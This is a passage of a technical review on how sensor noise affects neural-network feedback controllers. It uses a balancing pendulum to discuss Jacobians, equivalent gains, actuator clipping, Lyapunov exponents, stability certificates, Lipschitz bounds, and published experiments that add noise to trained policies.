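When the pendulum is upright and at rest, the slope of the network's action with respect to the angle is −25, the same as in the original rule. The slope's magnitude falls to 17 at a lean of 0.05 radians and to 7 at 0.1 radians. Gravity contributes a slope of +9.8, so the Jacobian at 0.1 radians indicates an unstable loop. The pendulum still returns from that lean, because the action there is −1.7 and gravity's pull is only 0.98.

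The Jacobian at 0.1 radians describes how small differences between motions change near that angle. If two pendulums start at rest at slightly different leans near 0.1 radians, the gap between them widens at first, even though both are returning to upright. The Jacobian therefore does not determine where a motion is going, and a stable Jacobian at the upright position does not prove that every motion ends there.

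In *Worrisome Properties of Neural Network Controllers and Their Symbolic Representations*, Cyranka, Church and Lessard trained a deep network to swing up and balance a pole on a cart. It scored about 383 out of a possible 500, with little variation between trials. Using computer arithmetic that tracks every rounding error, they proved that the controlled system also has periodic orbits, motions that repeat forever without settling at the upright position. The orbits exist in the simulator used for training and in variants with a different integration method and a different time step. They are small, so they hardly affect the average score.

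Cyranka and colleagues found much worse motions when they replaced the network with short formulas fitted to its actions. A published formula for balancing a pendulum brought all 100 test runs upright in the simulator it was designed for. When they changed only the integration method, some runs oscillated indefinitely, and the average score fell from −150 to −703, where zero is perfect. None of these experiments included sensor noise, but they show that a controller can have a high average score, or a good linear analysis at the target position, and still produce undesirable motions elsewhere.

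An engineer can compute the Jacobian at many operating points, as aircraft designers do for different speeds and altitudes. This helps when the operating point moves slowly compared with the controller. But sensor noise changes the readings at every step, so it can change the network's Jacobian within a single sampling interval.

### Responses that depend on amplitude and do not add up

The clipped pendulum policy also shows why a sine-wave test applies only to the amplitude tested. Suppose the motor follows the two-reading policy exactly up to a limit of ±2 rad/s². At 25 Hz, the policy has a gain of about 1,000, so a sine wave of 0.001 radians at the sensor produces a command of 1 rad/s², which the motor delivers in full. A sine wave of 0.01 radians produces a command of 10 rad/s², and the motor cuts off the peaks. The 25 Hz component of the resulting action corresponds to a gain of only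 about 250, so a test at the larger amplitude would understate the response to small noise by a factor of four.

Responses to separate inputs add in a linear loop but not in a nonlinear one. The textbook chapter *Describing Functions for Nonlinear Systems with Random Inputs* explains that a nonlinear element responds to each input with a gain that depends on all the others. For an element that cubes its input, the gain for a sine wave of amplitude A is ¾A² on its own. Adding noise of standard deviation σ raises the gain to ¾A² + 3σ², so a small sine wave that produces almost no output in a test without noise can produce a large one in a noisy loop.

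A nonlinear element's equivalent gain is the gain it applies to a signal when noise is present. This gain can be nonzero even where the Jacobian is zero. For example, a relay that outputs +D for any positive input and −D for any negative one has zero slope everywhere except at the jump. With noise of standard deviation σ, a small positive signal makes the output +D slightly more often than −D, and the equivalent gain is about 0.8 × D/σ. A fast oscillation can have a similar smoothing effect. *Dual-Input Describing Function (DIDF)*, another textbook chapter, uses this effect to study how a system that is already oscillating responds to slow commands.

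*Stochastic Linearization of Multivariate Nonlinearities* (Brahma and Ossareh, 2018) gives the general rule for several inputs. The rule uses the linear approximation with the smallest mean-square error when the inputs are Gaussian. Its weights are the slopes averaged over the noise, and its constant term is the average output. For a network that receives a window of readings, the engineer therefore replaces the Jacobian at one point with the Jacobian averaged over the noisy readings likely around that point.

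In a feedback loop, the equivalent gain depends on how widely the element's input varies, and that variation depends in turn on the gain. Brahma and Ossareh use a computer to solve for both together. They report fairly high accuracy in simulations of randomly generated loops, but those loops had a clipped actuator and a simple linear controller, and none contained a neural network.

### Noise that becomes a steady offset

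The constant term in Brahma and Ossareh's formula matters in practice because an element that responds differently to positive and negative inputs turns zero-mean noise into an output with a nonzero mean. The ReLU, a rectifier used in many networks, passes positive inputs unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Zero-mean Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ therefore produces an average output of σ/√(2π), or about 0.4σ.

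Suppose training leaves the pendulum policy with a speed weight of −7 when the estimated speed is positive and −6 when it is negative. This small difference hardly affects a noise-free simulation. The policy is equivalent to one with a weight of −6 everywhere plus a rectifier that subtracts the estimated speed when it is positive. With the fairly good sensor (σ = 0.001 radians), the two-reading speed estimate has a typical error of 0.14 radians per second. The rectifier turns this error into an average action of −0.056 rad/s², and the pendulum settles about 0.004 radians to one side. A constant sensor offset of σ would move it only 0.0016 radians.

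This effect does not appear in the Jacobian, which contains only slopes, and averaging many noisy readings in a test without feedback would not remove it. Steady errors also have other causes. Hartmann and colleagues' clone settled up to 0.5 millimetres or 0.5 degrees away from its target before they added the correcting network. They attribute this to differences between the training data and the states the clone reached. Their tests did not vary the sensor noise, so the results cannot show whether noise contributed.

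### Noise that changes what the memory holds

In a recurrent network, these offsets can build up in the memory and change how the network responds to later readings. Imagine a memory cell that tracks how fast the pendulum has been moving:

new memory = 0.9 × memory + 0.1 × size of the speed estimate

Suppose the network has also learned to damp faster motion more strongly, with a speed weight of 7 + 20 × memory. When the readings are exact and the pendulum is at rest, the memory is zero, so the speed weight is 7. The cell does not appear in the Jacobian at rest, because the memory only multiplies the speed, which is zero there.

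With σ = 0.001 radians, the speed estimate has an average size of about 0.11 radians per second. The memory settles near that value, as if the pendulum were constantly moving. The speed weight rises to about 9.3, and the noise in the action by about a third. A Jacobian computed with the memory at zero therefore describes a condition that never occurs once the sensor is noisy.

The example is artificial, but gated recurrent networks, including the kind Hartmann and colleagues used, multiply memory values by factors that depend on the readings and the memory. These factors determine how quickly the network forgets, so changes in them can lengthen or shorten its effective filter. An engineer can run the network with realistic noise and compute slopes at the memory states it reaches. The average of these slopes is a better guide than the slopes at rest, but it is not exact because the memory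 and its slopes vary together over time.

### How noise can topple a pendulum with good margins

A motor's limited range is a nonlinearity simple enough to analyze almost completely. The two-reading policy again serves as the example, with a motor that can deliver at most 2 rad/s² in either direction, enough to hold a motionless pendulum at a lean of up to 0.20 radians (12 degrees).

When noise alone has driven the motor to its limit, a slightly larger lean does not change the action at that step, so the pendulum's lean affects the action only at steps when the motor is within its limits. Brahma and Ossareh prove that the equivalent gain of a clipped element equals the probability that its input lies within the limits.

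Sensor noise of σ puts noise of 1,008σ into the requested action. The probability that a Gaussian variable with that standard deviation lies between −2 and 2 is

equivalent gain = erf(2/(√2 × 1,008σ))

where erf is the error function, which falls from 1 towards 0 as the noise grows. The clipped motor multiplies the loop's gain by this factor. The pendulum's lower gain limit is 0.39, as the previous section showed. Setting the formula equal to 0.39 gives

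σ = 0.0039 radians, or 0.22 degrees

Above this noise level, the motor's average push is weaker than gravity at every lean, and the pendulum falls. The next table shows what happens as the noise rises to that level. The recovery time is how long a small disturbance takes to shrink to 37 per cent of its initial size. The last column gives the largest lean from which the average action can return a motionless pendulum to upright.

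| Sensor noise σ (rad) | Equivalent gain | Recovery time (s) | Largest recoverable lean (rad) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| 0.001 | 0.95 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| 0.002 | 0.68 | 0.42 | 0.20 |
| 0.003 | 0.49 | 1.0 | 0.16 |
| 0.0037 | 0.41 | 6.7 | 0.08 |

The fairly good sensor has almost no effect on stability. Tripling its noise more than triples the recovery time, and slightly more noise than that makes the pendulum fall. The ten-reading line fit has a noise gain of 92, compared with 1,008 for the two-reading policy, so the same calculation gives a noise limit near 0.042 radians, or 2.4 degrees. The line fit's phase margin is 11 degrees smaller, but it tolerates about eleven times as much noise.

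Faster sampling lowers the noise limit. With readings every 0.001 seconds, the two-reading policy has a noise gain of about 9,900 and a noise limit of 0.0004 radians. The fairly good sensor's noise exceeds this limit, so a pendulum that balances safely at 100 readings per second would fall at 1,000, even though the shorter delay improves its phase margin.

These limits rest on two approximations. First, the calculation includes only the noise that the policy produces directly and leaves out the pendulum's own motion. That motion adds only a few per cent for the two-reading policy but more for the line fit, whose noise is slower and moves the pendulum further. Second, the formula assumes that the requested action is Gaussian. *Describing Functions for Nonlinear Systems with Random Inputs* reports that all the equivalent-gain methods it compared worked very well when the input was close to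 Gaussian, and that error came mainly from inputs that were not. The assumption is reasonable for the two-reading policy if the sensor noise is Gaussian, because that noise makes up nearly all of the requested action.

The actual limits are somewhat lower than the calculated ones. Clipping cuts successive random pushes by different amounts, so they cancel less completely and the remainder shakes the pendulum. Close to the limit, the average action brings the pendulum back upright slowly, and only from a small range of leans, so the shaking can push it out of that range.

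In this example, a classical stability margin predicts a noise limit if the calculation includes the motor's range. This margin is the lower gain limit, which engineers tend to worry about less than the upper one. An unstable machine needs a minimum amount of feedback to stay upright, and noise uses up the motor's capacity to supply it. The same noise would also weaken the feedback in a machine that stays upright without control, but that machine would not fall.

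### High rewards from diverging trajectories

Computing an equivalent gain is practical for a pendulum but less so for a walking robot, which has many joints, makes and breaks contact with the ground, and never settles at one operating point. Researchers can instead measure how a small difference between two runs changes over time. If the difference grows on average as e^(λt), λ is the loop's largest Lyapunov exponent. Nearby runs converge if λ is negative and separate if it is positive. *On Distributional Reinforcement Learning in Chaotic Dynamical Systems* (2026) describes 1/λ as roughly the time beyond which predicting the system's state becomes meaningless.

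A system with D state variables has D Lyapunov exponents, one for each independent direction, and their sum gives the growth rate of a small volume of states. If the largest exponent is positive but the sum is negative, the system is chaotic, meaning that small differences between runs grow while the runs all stay within a limited region.

Young and Pugeault (2024), in *Enhancing Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, measured these exponents for trained policies on seven simulated tasks. They trained each policy without noise, using three widely used algorithms and three runs per task. Soft Actor-Critic (SAC) and Twin Delayed Deep Deterministic Policy Gradients (TD3) learn directly from trials, while DreamerV3 also learns a model of the machine and trains the policy in it. To estimate the exponents, they changed each state variable by 0.0001, tracked the resulting differences for 1,000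 steps and rescaled them every 10 steps to keep them small. They repeated this from 20 starting states.

In the three simplest tasks (moving a point mass to a target, balancing a pole on a cart, and swinging the pole up), SAC and TD3 gave negative exponents. DreamerV3 gave small positive ones, and its runs kept circling within a region of high reward instead of settling. In the four harder tasks (making a two-legged walker stand, walk and run, and making a two-legged "cheetah" run), all three algorithms produced chaos. When the controller took no action, the largest exponent was zero in every task, so the divergence came from the learned feedback.

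In one example, Young and Pugeault changed the starting torso angle of a SAC-controlled walker by 0.0005 degrees. The runs visibly diverged after about 50 steps and ended with quite different total rewards.

Their remedy adds a penalty to DreamerV3's training. DreamerV3's internal model is random, so it can predict several futures from the same starting point. The penalty grows with the spread among three of these predictions, which favours policies that make the futures converge. The table gives the average results. The maximum score is 1,000, and the exponents are per step.

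| Task | Score, standard | Score, with penalty | Exponent, standard | Exponent, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point mass | 870 | 881 | 0.033 | −0.028 |
| Cart-pole balance | 979 | 971 | 0.025 | 0.023 |
| Cart-pole swing-up | 781 | 866 | 0.015 | 0.024 |
| Walker stand | 973 | 962 | 0.169 | 0.065 |
| Walker walk | 949 | 951 | 0.161 | 0.141 |
| Walker run | 646 | 698 | 0.135 | 0.111 |
| Cheetah run | 738 | 675 | 0.034 | 0.028 |

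With an exponent of 0.161, a small difference in state doubles about every four steps. The standard walking policy still scores 949 because its reward does not depend on every part of the state. A walking reward typically depends on the height and tilt of the torso and on forward speed. Two walkers that are upright and moving at the right speed earn the same reward even if one has its left leg forward and the other its right, which makes their states very different. A small error changes when a foot lands, which changes the next step, and the walker earns no extra reward for returning to its original timing.

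This explanation fits SAC and TD3, which converged on the simple tasks, where the reward favours one fixed position. It doesn't explain why DreamerV3 was slightly chaotic on the same tasks, so the learning algorithm matters too. In the four harder tasks, Young and Pugeault found that the sequence of rewards was also chaotic, and that a policy with a good average reward could do badly after a tiny change in its starting state.

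In a later paper, *GIFT*, Young and Pugeault (2026) use a second phase of training to make the reward cover the whole observation. They run a finished policy from 128 starting states, keep the highest-scoring run as a reference, and continue training with a new reward that depends only on how closely the machine follows that run. For SAC controlling a walking humanoid, this reduced the exponent from 0.192 to 0.0034 and slightly raised the original task's score, from 920 to 940, because the robot fell less often.

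The paper claims about a tenfold reduction for both SAC and a second algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimisation (PPO), but its results support this only for SAC. With PPO, the exponents fell by factors of 1.3 to 3.2 in five tasks and rose slightly in the walker's walking task. The PPO humanoids had not learned their tasks, scoring at most 84 out of 1,000, so their small exponents are not evidence of good control. All the exponents remained positive after the extra training. Young and Pugeault also warn that the method may work less well when the observations omit part of the state, as they do for a policy with only position sensors.

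A Lyapunov exponent measures whether a small error eventually dies away, while a noise gain measures how strongly new errors disturb the current action. The two-reading pendulum policy has an exponent of about −0.04 per step, so every small disturbance dies away, yet its action is very noisy. The policies in the 2024 experiments all received velocities directly, so they did not need to estimate them by differencing positions.

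The 2024 study also tested its policies with Gaussian noise on every observation, and the results did not follow the exponents closely. The penalty improved DreamerV3's scores under noise in four of six tasks, including the cart-pole swing-up, where the exponent had risen. In the walker's standing task, where the exponent fell the most among these six, the scores under noise were about the same with and without the penalty. Some of this mismatch may be chance, since each task had three training runs, but a lower exponent does not reliably indicate that a policy will tolerate a noisy sensor.

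## Guarantees that cover the whole network

A certificate is a proof that covers every input the network could receive, or every input within stated limits, rather than a single operating point. To build one, engineers replace each nonlinear function in the network with an inequality that it always satisfies. They then prove that the loop is stable for every function that satisfies the inequalities.

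### Proving stability from inequalities

The pendulum policy with a limited action, from the previous section, is simple enough to certify by hand. It is

action = −2 × tanh(s/2), where s = 25 × angle + 7 × angular speed

The output of tanh has the same sign as its input and is never larger in magnitude, so the action always equals −k × s for some k between 0 and 1. The value of k depends on s and stays above 0.5 while s is within ±3.83. The proof assumes only that k stays between 0.5 and 1, and allows any variation within that range.

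The proof also needs a Lyapunov function, a measure of distance from the upright rest position that shrinks along every motion. One that works is

V = 10 × angle² + 4 × angle × speed + speed²

By the equation of motion, V changes at a rate of −10.8 × angle² + 0.6 × angle × speed − 3 × speed² when k is 0.5, and −60.8 × angle² − 38.4 × angle × speed − 10 × speed² when k is 1. Both rates are negative for every motion, and so is the rate for any k in between, because it depends linearly on k. V therefore keeps shrinking as long as s stays within ±3.83. If the pendulum is released at rest from a lean of up to 0.145 radians, the shrinking of V keeps s within that range. The real limit is about 0.20 radians, and the proof gives a lower figure because it also covers variations in k that tanh never produces.

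The same method works for a network with many activation functions, the simple nonlinear functions that its units apply. If a unit receives v and outputs w, both tanh and the rectifier satisfy w × (v − w) ≥ 0. A certificate consists of a function V and a non-negative multiplier λ for each unit, such that

rate of change of V + 2λ₁w₁(v₁ − w₁) + 2λ₂w₂(v₂ − w₂) + … ≤ 0

for every state and every set of outputs w. In the real network the added terms are never negative, so V can never grow. The left side is a quadratic expression, so the condition amounts to a certain matrix having no positive eigenvalue. Engineers call this a matrix inequality, and standard software can search for a V and multipliers that satisfy it.

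An output of zero also satisfies w × (v − w) ≥ 0, so the proof must hold even if every activation function outputs zero. The linear part of the controller must therefore keep the machine stable by itself. In the pendulum example, k had to start at 0.5 instead of 0 because a pendulum with no feedback falls. A network certified this way for all inputs is in effect a stable linear controller with a nonlinear correction.

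### A disk margin for nonlinear controllers

Junnarkar, Arcak and Seiler (2024), in *Stability Margins of Neural Network Controllers*, used this approach to certify a disk margin. In the usual definition, δ is a complex number that can differ at each frequency, but a nonlinear network has no single frequency response. Junnarkar and colleagues instead let δ be any system, including a nonlinear or time-varying one, whose output has less than α² times the energy of its input. Energy is the square of the signal added up over time. This limit is another quadratic inequality, so it fits into the same matrix. For a linear controller, the new margin is at least as demanding as the old one.

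The training method alternates between a reinforcement-learning step, which changes the network's weights to raise the reward, and a software search for a robustness certificate for the new weights. If the search finds none, a projection step replaces the weights with nearby ones that have a certificate. Finding these nearby weights directly is difficult because the unknown weights multiply the unknown coefficients of V. A change of variables removes most of these products and makes the problem practical to solve.

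They tested the method in simulation on a cart carrying a flexible one-metre rod with a small mass at the tip. The controller measured only the tip's position and had two memory states and 16 activation functions. They required a disk margin of α = 0.353, which guarantees a gain margin of at least 3 decibels (a factor of about 1.4) and a phase margin of at least 20 degrees. Averaged over three training runs, the certified network earned a reward of about 2,250 out of a possible 4,000. A linear controller with the same guarantee earned about 1,500, and two kinds of unconstrained network earned about 3,000.

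The gap between 2,250 and 3,000 is a poor measure of how much performance is lost by requiring robustness. The reward gives up to one point per step for keeping the rod near its target and up to one for using little force. Over 2,000 steps, a controller that never pushes the cart collects 2,000 points just for using no force. In a companion paper with the same rod and reward, the unconstrained networks did not stabilise the rod. Comparing the two certified controllers is more informative, and shows that the nonlinear correction can improve the reward without losing the guarantee.

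The guarantee also applies only to the model used in the proof. Junnarkar and colleagues trained on the flexible rod but certified the margin on a simpler model with a rigid rod. Their theory covers a linear machine, which may include nonlinear or uncertain parts if they satisfy known quadratic inequalities, and a walking robot is hard to describe this way.

### Limiting the response to noise

A disk margin, even a certified one, does not limit how strongly sensor noise appears in the action, as the pendulum's two-reading policy showed. The companion paper provides a more suitable tool. Junnarkar, Arcak and Seiler (2024), in *Synthesizing Neural Network Controllers with Closed-Loop Dissipativity Guarantees*, replace the requirement that V never grows with a limit on how fast it can grow. Applied to sensor noise, the condition is

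rate of change of V ≤ γ² × noise² − action²

Adding this up over time shows that the energy of the action is at most γ² times the energy of the noise, plus a constant that depends on the starting state. Over a long run, the root-mean-square action is therefore at most γ times the root-mean-square noise, whatever the noise's frequencies. In a linear loop, the smallest possible γ is the largest noise-to-action gain over all frequencies.

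For the pendulum, this value is about 1,425 with two readings and about 240 with the ten-reading line fit. A limit of γ = 300 would rule out the two-reading policy and allow the ten-reading one, although their disk margins are nearly equal. The limit cannot be arbitrarily low, because no linear controller can stabilise this pendulum with γ below 4 × 9.8, or about 39. This bound follows from a standard argument for unstable machines.

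The method can limit how much measurement noise changes the action, but Junnarkar and colleagues did not test this use. On the flexible rod, they limited how far disturbances added to the action could move the cart, with a gain of at most 0.99. They also closed one gap in the margin experiment by adding enough uncertainty to the rigid model to include the flexible rod. The certified network again achieved higher reward than a linear controller with the same guarantee.

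They also trained a controller to balance a pendulum from its angle alone while using as little torque as possible. This time they guaranteed only stability. The unconstrained networks learned to apply no torque, which scored very well but let the pendulum fall. The certified network kept it upright with about a tenth of the linear controller's cost. The proof assumes continuous time, but the simulation updated the controller every 0.01 seconds, so the guarantee did not strictly apply to the simulated loop.

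Certification is hard to scale to large networks because the computation needed for a projection grows with roughly the sixth power of the number of activation functions and machine states combined. Doubling both multiplies it by 64. Training also became less stable in the pendulum test, where a network with 32 activation functions performed much worse on average than one with 16. The levitation clone of Hartmann and colleagues has 1,024 memory cells, far too many for this method. Junnarkar and colleagues also tried penalising violations of the matrix inequality instead of using the projection. This worked on the pendulum, but on the rod its reward was only about a quarter of the certified network's.

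### Recurrent policies and incomplete measurements

Certificates from 2025 and 2026 have extended this work in several ways. Of these, the one in *Learning practically stabilizing output-feedback nonlinear controllers* (Xie, Krupa and Bemporad, 2026) treats sensor noise most directly. Using a simulated chemical reactor, they trained a candidate V together with a recurrent network that imitates a predictive controller and its state estimator. V may rise for one step if a weighted sum of its values over two steps falls.

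Xie and colleagues prove that if this condition holds on every trajectory, apart from an allowance for noise and a constant, the reactor's state settles into a region around its target. The size of the region depends on the largest sensor error. They checked the condition on sampled simulations, which can show that it holds with high probability but not that it holds for every starting state. The theorem limits how far the reactor's state strays from its target but gives no useful limit on how much the action fluctuates.

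*Learning Provable Neural Network Observer for Uncertain Dynamical Systems* (2026) is mainly about networks that estimate a machine's state, but an appendix extends its method to recurrent controllers that receive only measured outputs. Training first penalizes violations of the stability condition at selected points, then ends by projecting the weights onto certified ones. This guarantees that errors shrink at a chosen rate.

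Other certificates apply less directly to the pendulum problem. *Recurrent neural network-based robust control systems with regional properties* (Ravasio, La Bella and colleagues, 2025) uses a recurrent network to model the machine, and uses matrix inequalities to design a conventional estimator and feedback law that tolerate estimation errors. *Implicit Neural Networks as Static Controllers* (2026) gives a way to prove that a memoryless network outperforms every memoryless linear controller that uses the same measurements. To balance the pendulum, such a network would need a window of past angles as its measurement.

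In *Learning Neural Controllers for Nonlinear Systems from Data*, Hu, Liu and Wang (2026) prove stability for more general nonlinear machines, using software that searches a region of states for counterexamples. Their controller needs the full state, including velocities. Their method tolerates errors only in the data used to identify the machine, so it does not address noise in the running loop.

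### Lipschitz bounds and short differences

A simpler approach limits the policy itself and needs no model of the machine. A function's Lipschitz constant, L, is its largest ratio of output change to input change anywhere. For a policy that takes a window of readings, the input change is usually the square root of the sum of the squared changes in the readings. Independent Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ in each reading produces a standard deviation of at most L × σ in the action, at any operating point. For a linear policy, L equals the noise gain, so the pendulum needs an L of about 1,008 with two readings and 92 with ten.

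A tight bound therefore conflicts with differencing over short intervals. If a designer limits L to 92 but keeps two readings and the spring weight of 25, the speed weight can be at most about 0.5 instead of 7, so a swing takes about 5 seconds to shrink to 37 per cent of its size. Keeping the original damping requires a longer window, which adds delay. At 1,000 readings per second, even a ten-reading window requires an L of about 780, because it spans only 0.009 seconds.

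A nonlinear network cannot avoid this conflict. In the earlier example of a pendulum leaning 0.02 radians, the designer's actions for falling outward and for returning differ by 1.4. With two readings, the newest is 0.020 in both cases, and the previous one is 0.019 if the pendulum is falling outward or 0.021 if it is returning. The two inputs differ by 0.002, so any network that gives both actions must have an L of at least 700. With ten readings at a constant speed, the inputs differ more, and the minimum L falls to about 41.

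Computing L exactly for a large network takes a lot of computation, so many methods multiply the bounds for each layer instead. The product can greatly overstate the policy's sensitivity. If one layer computes the pendulum's angle and speed from two readings and the next applies the designer's rule, the layers' bounds are 200 and 32, measured by the largest error in any single reading. Their product is 6,400, while the policy's actual constant by the same measure is 1,425. A designer who limits the product would restrict the policy more than the noise requires.

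A guarantee for a recurrent policy must bound the effect of its whole sequence of sensor readings. Bounding a single update is not enough, because errors stored in memory continue to affect later actions.

### What Lipschitz policies achieve

Nie, Ji and colleagues (2024), in *Improve Robustness of Reinforcement Learning against Observation Perturbations*, built a policy that scores each action in a fixed list and chooses the one with the highest score. No score can change by more than the largest change in any input, so input errors smaller than half the gap between the top two scores cannot change the choice. They trained the network to imitate an ordinary policy while keeping that gap large.

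In the video game RoadRunner, this method guaranteed that 99.98 per cent of the network's choices would stay the same under pixel changes of up to 1/255 of the brightness range. Attacks of that size reduced an ordinary network's score to zero. Under attacks five times as large, the certified network scored 40,905, compared with 43,697 without an attack. On four classic control tasks, including cart-pole, the certified network also lost reward more slowly than the policy it imitated as the attacks grew stronger.

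Such guarantees are weakest where balancing depends on small differences. In the example above, the controller has to push one way when the pendulum is falling outward and the other way when it is returning, but the two-reading histories for these cases are only 0.002 radians apart. A history halfway between them is within 0.001 radians of each, so no policy can guarantee both choices against errors larger than that. With ten readings, the limit rises to 0.009 radians.

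For continuous actions, *Robust Behavior Cloning Via Global Lipschitz Regularization* (Wu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) proves that the worst-case loss of reward is at most proportional to L times the size of the input error. The proof assumes that a small change in state or action only slightly changes the probabilities of what happens next. This assumption fails in a deterministic simulator, where two next states that differ at all count as completely different outcomes, however close they are. The standard versions of the tasks that Wu and colleagues tested are deterministic, so their measurements are better evidence than the theorem of how the method performs on those tasks.

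The networks learned to imitate expert policies from noise-free data, with and without a penalty that keeps the product of the layer bounds near a chosen value. The table gives average rewards with input errors of up to 0.03 (0.10 for cart-pole). The last two columns show results for the most damaging of the kinds of error tested, which included errors designed to cause harm.

| Task | Chosen bound | Random errors, ordinary | Random errors, bounded | Worst errors, ordinary | Worst errors, bounded |
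|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 50 | 2,087 | 2,647 | 889 | 1,094 |
| Walker | 30 | 4,370 | 4,368 | 1,394 | 2,268 |
| Humanoid | 5 | 5,244 | 5,313 | 2,348 | 3,548 |
| Cart-pole | 10 | 480 | 474 | 186 | 207 |

Without input errors, the bound lowered the average reward by about 2 per cent or less. It helped on every task against the worst errors, but against random errors it made a clear difference only for the hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. Rewards varied widely between episodes, with a standard deviation of about 850 for both hopper policies under random errors.

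All these policies received velocities directly, so they could still damp their motion under bounds of 5 to 50. A policy that must estimate velocity from closely spaced positions could lose much more performance under the same bounds.

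## Experiments that add noise to trained controllers

The calculations so far show how much noise a policy adds to its actions if it takes differences between closely spaced readings. Only experiments can show whether trained policies do this. A direct test has to add noise to the past positions from which a policy must infer speed. Many published noise tests use policies that receive velocities directly, so they only show how well a policy copes with wrong inputs in general.

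### A failure traced to a backward difference

Of the experiments described here, the one by Niu and colleagues comes closest. Their simulated system has two measured quantities, x₁ and x₂, and follows

rate of change of x₁ = a × x₂ + d

rate of change of x₂ = action

The task is to hold x₁ at a target while the input gain a and the disturbance d change without warning. Only the expert knows a and d. The student computes

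action = 100 × [(10 × error − difference) × (estimate of 1/a) + previous x₂ − newest x₂]

The error is the target minus x₁. The difference is the newest reading of x₁ minus the previous one, divided by the sampling interval of 0.0001 seconds. The difference equals a × x₂ + d, where d is the disturbance, so the student doesn't have to estimate d separately. A network estimates 1/a from 27 inputs: the error, x₂ and the difference, each at nine moments over the past 0.1 seconds.

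Niu and colleagues do not mention any sensor noise in the training data. In the test, they added noise to both measurements, ten times as much to x₂ as to x₁. The student never failed the task with σ up to 0.0001 on x₁. At σ = 0.001, its action reached its ±12,000 limit and it failed the difficult test case. Niu and colleagues identify the backward difference as the part most sensitive to noise.

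The noise gain formula agrees with these results. At this sampling interval, √2/h is about 14,100 per second, and the action law multiplies the difference by 100/a, which is 1,000 at the smallest gain tested (a = 0.1). With σ = 0.001, the difference alone therefore adds noise of about 14,100 to the requested action, and the limit would cut off about 40 per cent of the requests. The error term adds only 10 at this noise level, and the noise in x₂ adds 1.4. With σ = 0.0001, the noise from the difference is about 1,400, well below the limit. The formula predicts that one request in 20 would exceed the limit at σ = 0.0004, which is between the level the student tolerated and the level at which it failed.

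The size of the action noise doesn't fully explain the failure. If the estimate of 1/a were exact and the action had no limit, noise of 0.001 would move x₁ by less than 0.0001, because each sensor error enters the action twice, with opposite signs, and nearly cancels. The action limit breaks this cancellation. The noise may also have made the network's estimate of 1/a unreliable. Nine of the network's inputs are differences, and each would carry noise of about 14, while a disturbance that jumps by 2 changes the true rate by only 2. Adding noise to the formula alone, and then to the network alone, would have separated the two causes.

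The designers of this controller, not the network, chose the difference. Niu and colleagues also trained two networks that produced the action directly, one from the current readings and one from the history, but both failed all four of their ordinary test runs, so there was no working controller with a learned rate estimate to test under noise. The experiment confirms that a short difference can overwhelm a controller that contains a network, but it does not show whether training leads a network to use one.

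The conventional controller in the same study shows more clearly what tuning for accuracy can do. It estimates the disturbance with an observer whose gain, L, sets how fast it responds. Niu and colleagues raised L from 1,000 to 19,000, which lowered the tracking error by 9 per cent, and kept the highest setting that did not fail. Considered on its own, this observer has a noise gain of

L × √(2/(2 − L × h))

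The noise gain rises from about 1,000 per second to about 85,000, six times that of the simple difference. Raising L from 15,000 to 19,000 lowered the error by only 0.00006 but nearly tripled the noise gain. The formula gives an infinite gain at L = 20,000, the next setting tested, where all four runs diverged.

### Policies with a memory

The humanoid policy of Carroll and colleagues infers a missing velocity from its history. They varied a "noise level" from 0 to 0.24 and compared histories of 4, 8 and 16 steps. This resembles a test of sensitivity to sensor noise, but the noise was in the expert's recorded actions, not in the sensors.

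Longer histories made the policy worse. With histories of 4, 8 and 16 steps, it recovered from pushes in 99.5, 96.8 and 96.0 per cent of trials and reached 98, 87 and 75 per cent of its waypoints, respectively. Carroll and colleagues suggest that longer histories amplify accumulated errors or a mismatch between training and use. A line fit through 16 readings has about an eighth of the noise gain of a fit through four, so the benefit of a long history might outweigh the harm with a noisier sensor, but Carroll and colleagues did not vary sensor noise.

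This policy may not need differencing either, because it receives the joint velocities and the pelvis's rotation rate. While one foot is planted, these and the joint angles determine how fast the pelvis is moving. The policy's success on a real Unitree G1 is therefore weak evidence about differencing.

*Evaluating and Enhancing the Robustness of Proximal Policy Optimization to Test-Time Corruptions* (Rodić, 2025), a bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology, compares policies trained with a recurrent memory, with noise on every observation, with both, and with neither. The tasks were balancing a pole on a cart and driving in simulated highway traffic. Each version had five training runs of 100,000 steps, and each trained policy then played 100 episodes at each of six noise levels, from σ = 0 to σ = 0.5.

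On the cart-pole, the ordinary policy's score fell from nearly 500, the maximum, to about 160 at the highest noise level. With exact readings, the recurrent policy, also trained without noise, scored 229 points less than the ordinary one, but at σ = 0.5 it scored 132 points more. On the highway, the ordinary policy's score fell from about 30 to 10, while both versions trained with noise still scored more than 18.

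The cart-pole task supplies the velocities of the cart and the pole, so these policies would have gained little from estimating them by differencing successive readings. Rodić added noise with the same σ to every observation. Readings are 0.02 seconds apart, so differencing two angles would multiply the noise by 71, while the supplied velocity contains it only once. Memory could help here by averaging several noisy readings, which is a different benefit from recovering a missing velocity. The noise was also extreme, with the largest σ more than twice the lean of about 0.21 radians that ends an episode.

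The thesis is inconsistent on two important points. It gives the training noise as 0.1 in one place and 0.2 in another. Its results rank the recurrent policy first for robustness on the cart-pole, but its conclusion ranks the memoryless policy trained with noise first on both tasks. The robustness score divides a policy's average reward under noise by its reward without noise, which inflates the score of a policy that performs poorly without noise, as the recurrent one did. The thesis modestly supports training with noise but does not show how the policies failed.

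### Earlier tests of noise in general

Experiments from 2019 to 2023 showed that sensor noise can severely degrade policies that receive velocities directly as inputs. In *Reinforcement Learning with Simple Sequence Priors*, Saanum, Éltető and colleagues (2023) trained policies without sensor noise and tested them on seven simulated control tasks with noise on every observation, at levels from 0.01 to 0.5. The reward of policies trained with the SAC algorithm fell to 30 per cent of its noise-free value, though the paper does not tie that figure to one noise level.

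Saanum and colleagues also trained a version that earned extra reward for action sequences that a file-compression program could shorten. Its reward fell to 28 per cent of the noise-free level, proportionally a slightly larger drop than ordinary SAC's, but it still earned more than the other methods at every noise level because it had started higher. Ranking methods by the fraction of reward they keep can therefore reverse their order when ranked by reward. All these policies acted on the current observation alone, so none could have calculated the difference between successive readings.

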